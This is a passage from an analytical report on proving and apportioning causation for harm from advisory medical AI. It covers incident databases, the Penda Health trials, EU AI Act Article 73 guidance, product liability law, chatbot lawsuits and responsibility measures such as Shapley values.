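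About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions. No report gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 73% don't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. An investigator would struggle to establish who saw the output, let alone whether it changed a decision.

The category of an event can also be misleading. Two reports are classified as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case, the family later said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. By contrast, a remote heart monitor has only two reports, but both concern emergency alerts that never reached the intended recipients, which could kill someone if it happened again.

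Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. According to *From model failure to system harm*, only 16% described actual harm, while 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Babic and colleagues cite evidence from 2015 to 2021 that user errors and the way people use these devices in practice are particularly likely to cause harm. A search limited to software faults would therefore miss some of the most important cases.

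### Why harm through a decision goes unreported

Users notice when software crashes, but they can't tell a wrong estimate from a right one by looking at it. Suppose the chest-pain tool assesses 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 have clots. At the invented rates used earlier, wrong estimates cause 60 deaths. Most of these patients die after they have gone home, perhaps in another hospital. A report can be filed only if someone learns of the death, finds out that a clot caused it, discovers that the tool gave a low estimate, and suspects that the estimate contributed to the death.

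*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) gives several reasons why people fail to report events involving medical devices. They may not connect the event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting is uncommon. Physicians who use advisory AI probably also have a personal reason not to report, since reporting that a wrong AI estimate led to a missed clot means reporting that they missed it.

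The idea of a malfunction doesn't fit predictions well either. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that calculates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That one case doesn't establish a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no individual report would reveal it. Physicians may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it.

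People may disagree about whether a report belongs in the database even when it describes harm that came about through a decision. In one case, an analysis of a patient's heart wrongly came back negative. The patient later had severe chest pain, and a scan revealed the error. The company traced it to an analyst's mistake, not the software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category. That seems too strict. If doctors delayed treatment because of the false result, it contributed to the harm, regardless of who made the error.

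Some AI tools are not regulated as medical devices, so harm from them might never appear in a device database. For example, Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the AI tool in a large trial, described below, was outside its remit.

### Counting outcomes with and without the tool

Incident reports depend on someone suspecting that the software contributed to harm. Outcome monitoring covers all patients and counts how many come to harm with the tool and without it, so it can detect harm that nobody has connected with the software.

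A hospital group that can't install a tool everywhere at once can choose at random which clinics start first, then compare them with those still waiting. Suppose the share of missed clots falls from 20% to 17% in the clinics that have started, and from 20% to 19% in the others. One percentage point of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because of new staff or a change of season, which leaves two points attributable to the tool. If the group had looked only at rates before and after installation, it would have attributed all three points to the tool.

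Assigning individual clinicians at random is another option. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has done this with AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own.

The early safety checks show how much the results depend on the reviewers. Penda's own staff audited 100 uses of the first version and found no harmful advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 uses of that version and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 uses would be less than 1 in 3,000, so the two groups probably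 applied different standards.

The panel could also compare each clinician's notes from before and after the advice. In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful recommendation appeared at least partly in the final notes. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. In another 118 visits, the advice removed at least part of a risk present in the clinician's first notes.

### The 2025 rollout and its safety reports

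In early 2025, Penda gave a new version of its AI tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The tool runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red one before continuing. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

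The benefit to patients was less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Any Penda employee can file a safety report, and staff filed 12 during the study, 7 of them about patients in the AI group. For each of the 7, reviewers considered whether the tool's advice had caused harm, had failed to prevent it, or could have prevented it if the clinician had seen and followed it. For the 5 reports from the other group, they could ask whether the tool would have helped, because it had been running silently in what Penda calls shadow mode, recording the alerts it would have shown.

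Each group had one death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the hidden software had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not display reliably at that stage. The reviewers judged that the tool might have prevented both deaths.

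The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but that finding depends partly on what the tool is compared with. In three cases from the AI group, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. The reviewers concluded that the tool hadn't changed the course of these visits. Compared with correct advice, though, these omissions may have been a cause of any harm that followed. A safety report is unlikely to settle whether they also falsely reassured the clinicians.

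### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with more complete follow-up, which ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

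Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result can reverse like this because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but its confidence interval includes no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

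There were 33 serious adverse events, including 6 deaths. Agweyu and colleagues explain that a study physician reviewed each event with the lead researcher, and an independent panel then made the final decision about its cause. The panel attributed none of the events to the tool.

This is only partly reassuring. Even if the panel judged every case correctly, finding no such harm among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,600. With Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean serious harm to about 250 patients annually. The researchers acknowledge that the trial couldn't rule out rare harms. Simulations indicated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

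The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases and partly followed it in 573. But a review of red alerts can't show how often the tool showed green when it should have shown red, the error most likely to give false reassurance.

### From totals to single cases

A trial's overall result can be a poor guide to the cause of a single death. At the invented rates, the chest-pain tool lowers deaths from 90 to 69 per 1,000 patients with clots, so the simple formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower limit of zero. That limit applies when investigators know only that the physician used the tool and the patient died, but the woman's investigators also know that her estimate was wrong.

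Shadow mode makes it possible to use that information. If the software records its estimate for every patient but shows it to only a random half of physicians, researchers can compare patients who had the same kind of estimate:

| Tool's estimate | Patients with clots | Deaths if hidden | Deaths if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 81 | 54 |
| Wrong | 100 | 9 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 69 |

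Showing the estimates lowers deaths overall but raises them in the second row. For a patient who died after a wrong estimate, the probability that the estimate was necessary for the death is at least (15 − 9)/15, or 0.40 as before. Evidence about the individual case, such as a cancelled scan order, can raise or lower this figure.

The comparison also shows whether physicians tend to misjudge the same patients as the tool. If they do, there might be 13 deaths in the second row when the estimate is hidden, and the lower limit would fall to 2/15, or 0.13. However, researchers would need very many patients to measure the second row accurately, because most patients have no clot and most estimates are correct.

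Incident reports can also help with single cases. Proven earlier cases would justify adding the point that the Naranjo scale gives for previous reports, but a detailed pattern is more useful. If many reports involve patients whose earlier clots were missing from the input, investigators can check the woman's record for the same gap, then replay her case with the entry restored to test whether the gap affected the AI's advice.

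Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny as claims of harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. She may well be right, but she was judging what would have happened otherwise after she already knew the outcome. Her notes from before the alert would be better evidence.

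## How much proof regulators and courts require

A probability of 0.48 that the low-risk estimate caused the woman's death is high enough for the hospital to alert a regulator, but too low for a court to order the developer to compensate her family. A mistaken alert wastes a few hours of someone's time, while a mistaken court order makes the developer pay for a death it did not cause.

Let p be the probability that the output was a cause, F the cost of acting when it was not, and M the cost of failing to act when it was. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a threshold:

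p > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real warning does 19 times as much damage as a needless report, a regulator should want a report whenever p exceeds 0.05. Civil courts in effect treat a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, so their threshold is 0.5. An order to correct or withdraw a product depends on a different probability, because such an order concerns future patients.

### When a developer must report

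Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" covers harm that results from a person's decision based on a system's advice.

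Under the EU AI Act, a developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its AI system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. After a death, suspicion of a link is enough, and the limit is 10 days. The Act doesn't give a numerical probability for either standard. It lets developers send an incomplete report first, which makes sense for an early warning, since few could replay a case and interview a physician within 10 days.

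An event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. A developer that sincerely believes the physician was the sole cause could therefore argue that it never learned of a serious incident and that the 15-day deadline never started to run.

### The Commission's draft guidance

Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 adopts the but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if its absence would have prevented the harm "in its concrete form". The draft also accepts cases in which the harm would probably not have occurred without it, but describes that probability as both "reasonably likely" and "more probable". A probability of 0.48 could be "reasonably likely" but is too low to be "more probable". "Reasonably likely" fits better with the Act, which requires only a reasonable likelihood.

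The draft does not name a baseline, but its wording suggests a tool that works properly. If the malfunction is the wrong estimate, removing the malfunction leaves a working tool, and the probability for the chest-pain case is 0.72. A developer that preferred 0.48 would have to argue that the baseline should be no tool at all.

The words "in its concrete form" presumably refer to the death that occurred, at that time and in that way. If the woman would have died a month later anyway, the estimate could still be a cause. But the words do not help when two sources of wrong advice would each have been enough to cause the death. If a senior colleague had independently called her low risk, she would have died in the same way without the estimate, and someone reading paragraph 13 literally would not report the incident. The final text could fix this by also covering incidents that contributed to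 the harm.

It is also unclear whether errors within a tool's declared failure rate count. Paragraph 10 defines a malfunction partly as a failure to achieve the developer's documented performance, which would leave out a false low estimate within an accepted 2% failure rate. Paragraph 12 lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, without excluding expected ones.

The draft's examples of indirect harm support a broad reading. In one, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, which leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. Another closely resembles the chest-pain case: a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The Commission evidently thinks software can be a cause of harm even when a doctor freely makes the decision.

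### The exclusion of unexpected user errors

Paragraph 14 could narrow paragraph 13 considerably. It limits causation to systems in their intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use or from users' "unexpected errors". A developer could argue that any physician who sends home a patient with a lung clot has made an error, and that it expected physicians to examine their patients properly.

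That argument should usually fail. Experiments have repeatedly found that people follow wrong advice, and Article 14 of the Act requires developers to make human overseers aware of automation bias, so a developer can hardly call such an error unexpected. If paragraph 14 excluded physicians who trust a wrong output, it would also exclude the Commission's example of the misled physician.

The exclusion applies more naturally to unusual cases. Suppose a physician reads the wrong patient's estimate. If the software shows two patients with similar names side by side, the mistake is foreseeable, and the developer should report any serious harm. If the physician misreads a printout left on a desk, the developer has little to learn from it.

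Paragraph 14 has a deeper problem because it refers to what an incident is "due to", as if each incident had one cause. If a death would not have happened without both a wrong estimate and a careless physician, paragraph 13 includes the case but paragraph 14 may exclude it. Early warning would work better if developers reported such cases and left the user's share of the blame to be decided later.

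The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The final guidance was still unpublished in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Why most medical harm falls outside Article 73

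Article 73 will seldom apply to the draft's medical examples. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, while deaths and injuries are reported under the device regulations. The draft has a space for an example of a device incident that developers would still have to report under the AI Act, but the European Commission left it blank.

A clot tool that performs much worse for patients of one ethnic group might breach fundamental rights, but the draft limits reports about those rights to breaches that interfere with them significantly and "on a large scale". One woman's death would not qualify without evidence about many other patients.

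The same restriction affects lending and hiring. Paragraph 13 of the draft gives the example of a lender refusing a loan after a credit score wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable. A single refusal probably would not need a report, because it is not a death, an injury or a large-scale breach of rights, but a model that led lenders to refuse applicants from whole neighbourhoods would need one. For these uses, a developer may therefore need statistics on many decisions before it has anything to report, even though the reports are meant to give early warning.

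The duty has little practical effect yet because the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the Act and shows none to the text of Article 73. But a new provision sends some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. It would cover, for example, reports about a high-risk hiring tool from the same company that built the underlying general-purpose model.

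### "Caused or contributed" in American device law

American device regulations set a lower and clearer standard of proof. A manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The regulations define this to include any event in which the device was or may have been a factor, for reasons such as malfunction, poor design, inadequate labelling or user error.

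This definition avoids two of the problems in the European draft. "Contributed" covers the case where the estimate and the colleague were each enough to persuade the physician, and because the definition includes user error, a manufacturer can't dismiss a report on the grounds that a physician was careless. A manufacturer does not have to report an event if a medically qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part in it. That conclusion would be justified if the physician never opened the chest-pain tool, but probably not if the physician opened it and claims to have ignored it.

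The regulations also state that a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. Few manufacturers would report on suspicion alone if a court could treat the report as an admission.

### Ordering a correction

An authority that orders a developer to change or withdraw a tool has to predict what the tool will do next. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The article refers to the general EU regulation on market surveillance, which bases a finding of serious risk on the nature of the hazard and its likelihood, and doesn't require proof that the hazard has already killed a particular person.

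Suppose investigators find that the chest-pain tool gives low estimates whenever a patient's earlier clots are missing from the input. An authority could order a correction on that evidence alone, even if the woman's physician never saw the estimate. But proof that the estimate caused her death would not by itself justify withdrawing the tool. At the invented rates, the tool prevents a net 21 deaths per 1,000 patients with clots, so withdrawing it would lead to more deaths unless hospitals had something better.

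The right amount of proof therefore also depends on what the authority orders. A warning message about incomplete histories does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Withdrawing the tool could do serious harm, so an authority should want good evidence about its overall effect first.

Authorities can demand better evidence than a family or a hospital usually has. Osborne Clarke reproduces the provisions that give authorities full access to a developer's documentation and its training and test data when their work requires it. They can also obtain the source code if testing has proved insufficient and they need it to check compliance. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep data and documents. An early order could preserve the software version needed for a replay.

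### More likely than not

American and English courts normally award compensation if the claimant shows that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the harm. German law sets a higher standard, requiring the judge to be convinced of the facts to the point that no reasonable doubt remains. After a gross medical error, however, the burden of proof on causation shifts to the defendant.

The comparison in such a case depends on the wrong. A court does not simply remove the software. It asks what would have happened if this defendant had behaved properly, so the same death can give different results against different defendants:

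| Defendant and alleged wrong | What would have happened otherwise | Probability that the wrong caused her death | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, for missing the clot | The physician finds the clot | 0.80 | Yes |
| Developer, for a defective estimate | The tool gives correct advice | 0.72 | Yes |
| Hospital, for installing an unproven tool | The physician has no tool | 0.48 | No |

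These are the probabilities derived earlier for a patient whose clot the physician missed, and they do not show whether any of the three did wrong.

The developer's figure slightly favors the family, because a tool without the defect would still make some mistakes and might have been wrong about this woman too. If a sound tool would have been right about nine in ten such patients, the probability falls from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65. It falls below one half only if a sound tool would have been wrong about more than three in ten.

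When the probability of causation is close to the legal threshold, a small piece of evidence can decide the case. The cancelled scan order described earlier raised that probability from 0.48 to about 0.69, enough for the family to succeed on causation against the hospital. Courts also tend to distrust statistics that are not about the person in the case, so a judge may find a log of that one decision more persuasive than a large clinical trial.

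The rule is all or nothing. If 100 families brought identical claims, each with a 0.48 probability that the wrong caused the death, none would receive anything, although the wrong would have caused about 48 of the deaths. At 0.72, all 100 would receive full compensation, including about 28 whose relatives would have died anyway.

### Whether the physician's decision breaks the chain

Most claims must pass the but-for test, but passing it may not be enough. A defendant can argue that someone else's later conduct was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation, though carelessness alone does not normally break it. American courts ask whether the later conduct was foreseeable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that arise from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

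A careless developer of a clot tool creates the risk that physicians will believe wrong estimates. When a physician believes one and a patient dies, the harm comes from that risk, so it would be strange to treat the physician's reliance as an outside event that breaks the chain of causation. The argument for a break is stronger if the physician knew that the estimate was wrong. Suppose the physician had read about the woman's earlier clot, realized that the tool had missed it, and sent her home anyway to free a bed. A court might well find that this decision broke the chain, and the estimate may not have been a but-for cause either.

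The learned intermediary rule gives American developers a different defence. It comes from cases about prescription drugs, in which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the manufacturer failed to warn adequately, the patient must generally still prove that a proper warning would have changed the doctor's decision.

For the chest-pain tool, the rule would probably defeat a claim that the developer should have warned the woman herself. If the developer never told physicians that missing histories produce falsely low estimates, her family would have to show that this physician would have acted on such a warning. This is another but-for test, applied to the warning instead of the estimate, and the family would find it hard to meet if the physician never read the instructions.

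The rule is less convincing when the product gives the doctor a wrong estimate, because it assumes that the doctor has accurate information about the product's risks and can weigh them for the patient. A wrong estimate is an error in the information itself, and the doctor may be unable to check it. The rule also concerns warnings, so it does not generally protect a manufacturer whose product has a defective design.

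### Compensation for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused to do this by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis, he received nothing for the lost 17 percentage points.

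The highest court of Massachusetts took the other view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor had failed to diagnose stomach cancer. The court subtracts the patient's chance of survival after the error from the chance before it, and awards that percentage of full compensation.

The method gives a low figure in the chest-pain case. At the invented rates, 91% of patients with clots survive without advice and 85% survive after a wrong estimate. The difference is 6 percentage points, so if full compensation were $1 million, the family would receive $60,000. Given that the physician missed the clot and the patient died, the probability that the estimate caused her death is 0.48. Compensation based on that probability would be $480,000.

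Of 1,000 patients who get a wrong estimate, 60 die because of it. Those 60 are 6% of all the patients, but 48% of the 125 who die after a missed clot. If all 1,000 could claim 6%, the total would equal full compensation for 60 deaths, but survivors can't claim for a death. If only the families of the 150 who died receive 6% each, the total covers 9 deaths. Paying 48% to the families of the 125 who died after a missed clot covers all 60. The two methods give nearly the same result when a patient has almost no chance of survival after the error, as with many late cancer diagnoses, but a missed lung clot is still usually survivable.

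Even where courts accept the doctrine, it may not apply to the claim for which a plaintiff needs it. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice. The woman's family could then use the doctrine against the physician, where they don't need it because 0.80 already satisfies the ordinary rule, but they might not be able to use it against a company that supplied software.

### The new European rules on defective products

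Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A major update or other substantial modification after that date can bring an existing tool under the new rules.

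The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, to whatever standard national law requires. But if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the directive lets them ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

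Once the defect is established, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Death from an untreated clot is a typical result of a tool that wrongly reassures physicians. The developer would then have to prove that the estimate made no difference, perhaps with a note showing that the physician had already decided. General statistics would not easily help the developer, because the natural comparison is with a tool that has no defect, and at 0.72 the figures support the family's case.

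In especially complex cases, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are "likely" but would have excessive difficulty proving them. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The directive does not define "likely". If it means a probability of more than 50%, the presumption helps claimants little in countries that already use that standard, but a great deal in Germany, where they would otherwise have to convince the court. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

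Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A physician's carelessness therefore does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the woman's family. The article applies only where the defect was a cause, so a developer could still argue under national law that the physician's decision broke the causal link between the defect and the harm. An injured person's own fault can reduce the payment, which matters for people who act on a chatbot's advice themselves.

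The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to some property, and loss of data. A person who is refused a loan or a job has usually suffered none of these and must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

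Victims of bad advice may have lost less from the withdrawal than people who regret it think. According to a recital in the proposal, there was no need to cover cases in which an AI system only provided information or advice that a human then took into account. The reasoning was that the damage could be traced to a human act or omission, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

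That reasoning is wrong for the chest-pain case. The woman's death is easy to trace to the missing scan, but her family also has to show why the physician did not order one. Two of the hardest things to establish arise only when there is a tool: whether the physician read its estimate, and what the physician would have done without it.

### When the evidence is missing

Claimants often lack the logs needed to answer these questions, and courts can sometimes draw conclusions against whoever was responsible for the missing records. Under the American federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. This would not apply to a hospital whose system routinely overwrote the display log before anyone expected a lawsuit. Nor would it apply to a developer whose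 software never recorded whether physicians opened an estimate, because no record existed.

English courts can be more generous to claimants when evidence is missing because the defendant breached its duty. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship worker had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise on board, although it had a duty to. The Court of Appeal held that an employer in that position could not benefit from the lack of measurements, and that the judge should have viewed the worker's evidence more favourably.

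The same reasoning could apply to AI logs once the European duty to keep them takes effect. A missing log is a good reason to believe a physician who remembers opening the estimate, but not to conclude that the estimate changed the decision, since even a complete log might not have shown that.

### What courts have decided so far

Courts have little experience with advisory AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), by Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University, identified 51 American decisions about physical injuries involving software. Most concerned conventional programs. They included cases about software that hospitals use to manage care, clinicians who relied on a program's output, and software inside devices such as surgical robots. Because the cases are so few and varied, lawyers can use them more as analogies than as a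 source of rules.

Cases about bad advice in print offer another analogy, and they mostly favour the publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. An American appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that a newspaper is not defective merely because its health advice is wrong.

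A clot tool is much more like the chart than the book because it processes one patient's data for one decision. A chatbot that answers general health questions is harder to classify, and its developer would surely cite both cases.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in US federal court after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with the company's chatbot characters. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Courts assume at that early stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered that question.

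*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, raises the causal question more directly. The parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing the death in its November reply, saying that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

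The earlier thoughts are relevant to the but-for test but don't settle it, because a person at long-standing risk can still die when he otherwise would not have. The messages urging him to seek help are relevant to the same test, since the full effect of the conversations includes both protective and harmful replies. The terms of use concern fault and defences such as misuse. In the bromide poisoning case, the exact exchange with ChatGPT is unknown. Here the family has the saved conversations, so the dispute over causation can focus on what he would have done without the replies.

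## Dividing responsibility among decision-maker, deployer and developer

More than one party can cause the same death. The probabilities of causation calculated earlier for the physician (0.80), the developer (0.72) and the hospital (0.48) add up to 2, which is possible because the woman's survival could depend on all three parties at once. These probabilities therefore can't be used as each party's share of the blame or compensation.

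### Shapley values

The method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's achievements among its members can also be used to divide harm. An investigator starts with everyone behaving properly, introduces the parties' failings one at a time, and records how much each failing raises the risk. The result depends on the order, so the investigator repeats this for every possible order and averages each party's contributions.

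Suppose three things went wrong in the chest-pain case. The tool gave a low estimate because it overlooked an earlier clot. The hospital had stopped asking a senior physician to review patients before they went home. The physician accepted the estimate without reading the woman's chart, which contained a letter about the earlier clot. These are invented rates for such patients:

| What went wrong | Clots missed |
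|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the hospital's failing, the physician's or both | 5% |
| The developer's failing only | 14% |
| The developer's and the hospital's | 20% |
| The developer's and the physician's | 38% |
| All three | 50% |

Together, the failings add 45 percentage points to the miss rate. If the developer's are counted first, then the hospital's, then the physician's, they add 9, 6 and 30 points. In the reverse order, the physician's and the hospital's add nothing and the developer's add all 45. Averaged over all six possible orders, the developer's add 26 points (58% of the total), the physician's 14 (31%) and the hospital's 5 (11%).

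The method can divide responsibility in a case where the but-for test fails. If the tool and a senior colleague both give wrong advice, and either would have been enough to persuade the physician, the method assigns half the responsibility to each.

But someone has to decide what counts as a failing, because the arithmetic can't show which standard is right. If the standard is that a physician should scan every patient with chest pain, and this would have kept the miss rate at 5%, the physician's contribution rises from 14 points to 20.5, the same as the developer's.

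Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley values can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. The objection is fair if the calculation compares outcomes with and without a party, since a tool that does most of the work will also make most of the mistakes. It is weaker here, because only failings count as contributions.

### Counting the actions that would have to change

Triantafyllou and colleagues build on a measure of responsibility by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. If *k* actions would have to change to prevent the harm, and *m* of them belong to one party's part in the cause, that party's degree of responsibility is *m*/*k*. If the wrong estimate alone led to the miss, its degree is 1. If the colleague's advice would also have been enough to cause the miss, both would have to change, and each gets 1/2. The degrees can add up to more than 1,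 because two parties who could each have prevented the death alone both get 1.

Oddly, this measure can give a tool a lower degree of responsibility when it has two chances to mislead the physician instead of one. Suppose the tool shows a low estimate when the woman arrives, and would have shown one at discharge if it had not shown one earlier. Preventing the miss now takes two changes, so the tool's degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave a party's own backup actions out of *k*, which restores the degree to 1.

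They also point out that Chockler and Halpern use only the cause that gives a party its highest degree, and so ignore how many causes it took part in. Their alternative averages over all the causes, with a weight *b* for each:

degree = sum of (b × m/k) / sum of b

The user chooses the weights, and the choice of causes also affects the result. In the simulated card game described earlier, correcting for causes that broke the researchers' conditions changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. A hospital and a developer could therefore agree on every fact and still calculate quite different degrees of responsibility.

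### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin want the division to reflect what a party should have known or considered, as well as what it caused. Their method has four main steps:

1. Model the decision system twice, once with the AI and once with humans making every decision.
2. Calculate how much the AI raises the probability of a bad outcome, counting any reduction as zero. Multiply this by a factor between 0 and 1 that allows for savings in cost or time.
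3. Separate the avoidable outcomes, which humans alone would have prevented, from the inevitable ones. Divide the inevitable ones by whether the AI referred the case to a human.
4. Assign inevitable outcomes to the human if the AI referred the case. Assign all the others to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for referring cases.

One of the two case studies uses 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or as normal. A weak image classifier stood in for the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The weak classifier decided alone when it was confident and referred the other images to the stronger one. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.896 for the stronger classifier alone to 0.831 for the pair.

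| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
| Inevitable, not referred | 83 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
| Inevitable, referred | 2 | The doctor |

The 83 errors in the middle row are the controversial ones, because the "doctor" would have made them too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept that holding the AI responsible for them seems counterintuitive, but argue that a responsible AI should always allow for the possibility that a human could help, even when it turns out that the human couldn't have. This is a sensible standard for judging a system's design. However, using it to assign responsibility for particular injuries conflicts with the usual view that nobody is responsible for a harm they did not help to cause.

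The system in this study made most of its mistakes in cases it did not refer to anyone, so it was not purely advisory. The results look different when a person decides every case. After a wrong low-risk estimate, physicians miss 500 of every 1,000 clots. Without the tool, they would have found 300 of those 500 and still missed the other 200. If every case counts as referred, the method assigns responsibility for the 300 to the AI and its designer and for the 200 to the physicians. This division can't be right, because it assigns no responsibility to a physician who would have found the clot unaided but trusted the wrong estimate despite a plain warning in the chart.

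### Inputs that an oversight body could hardly obtain

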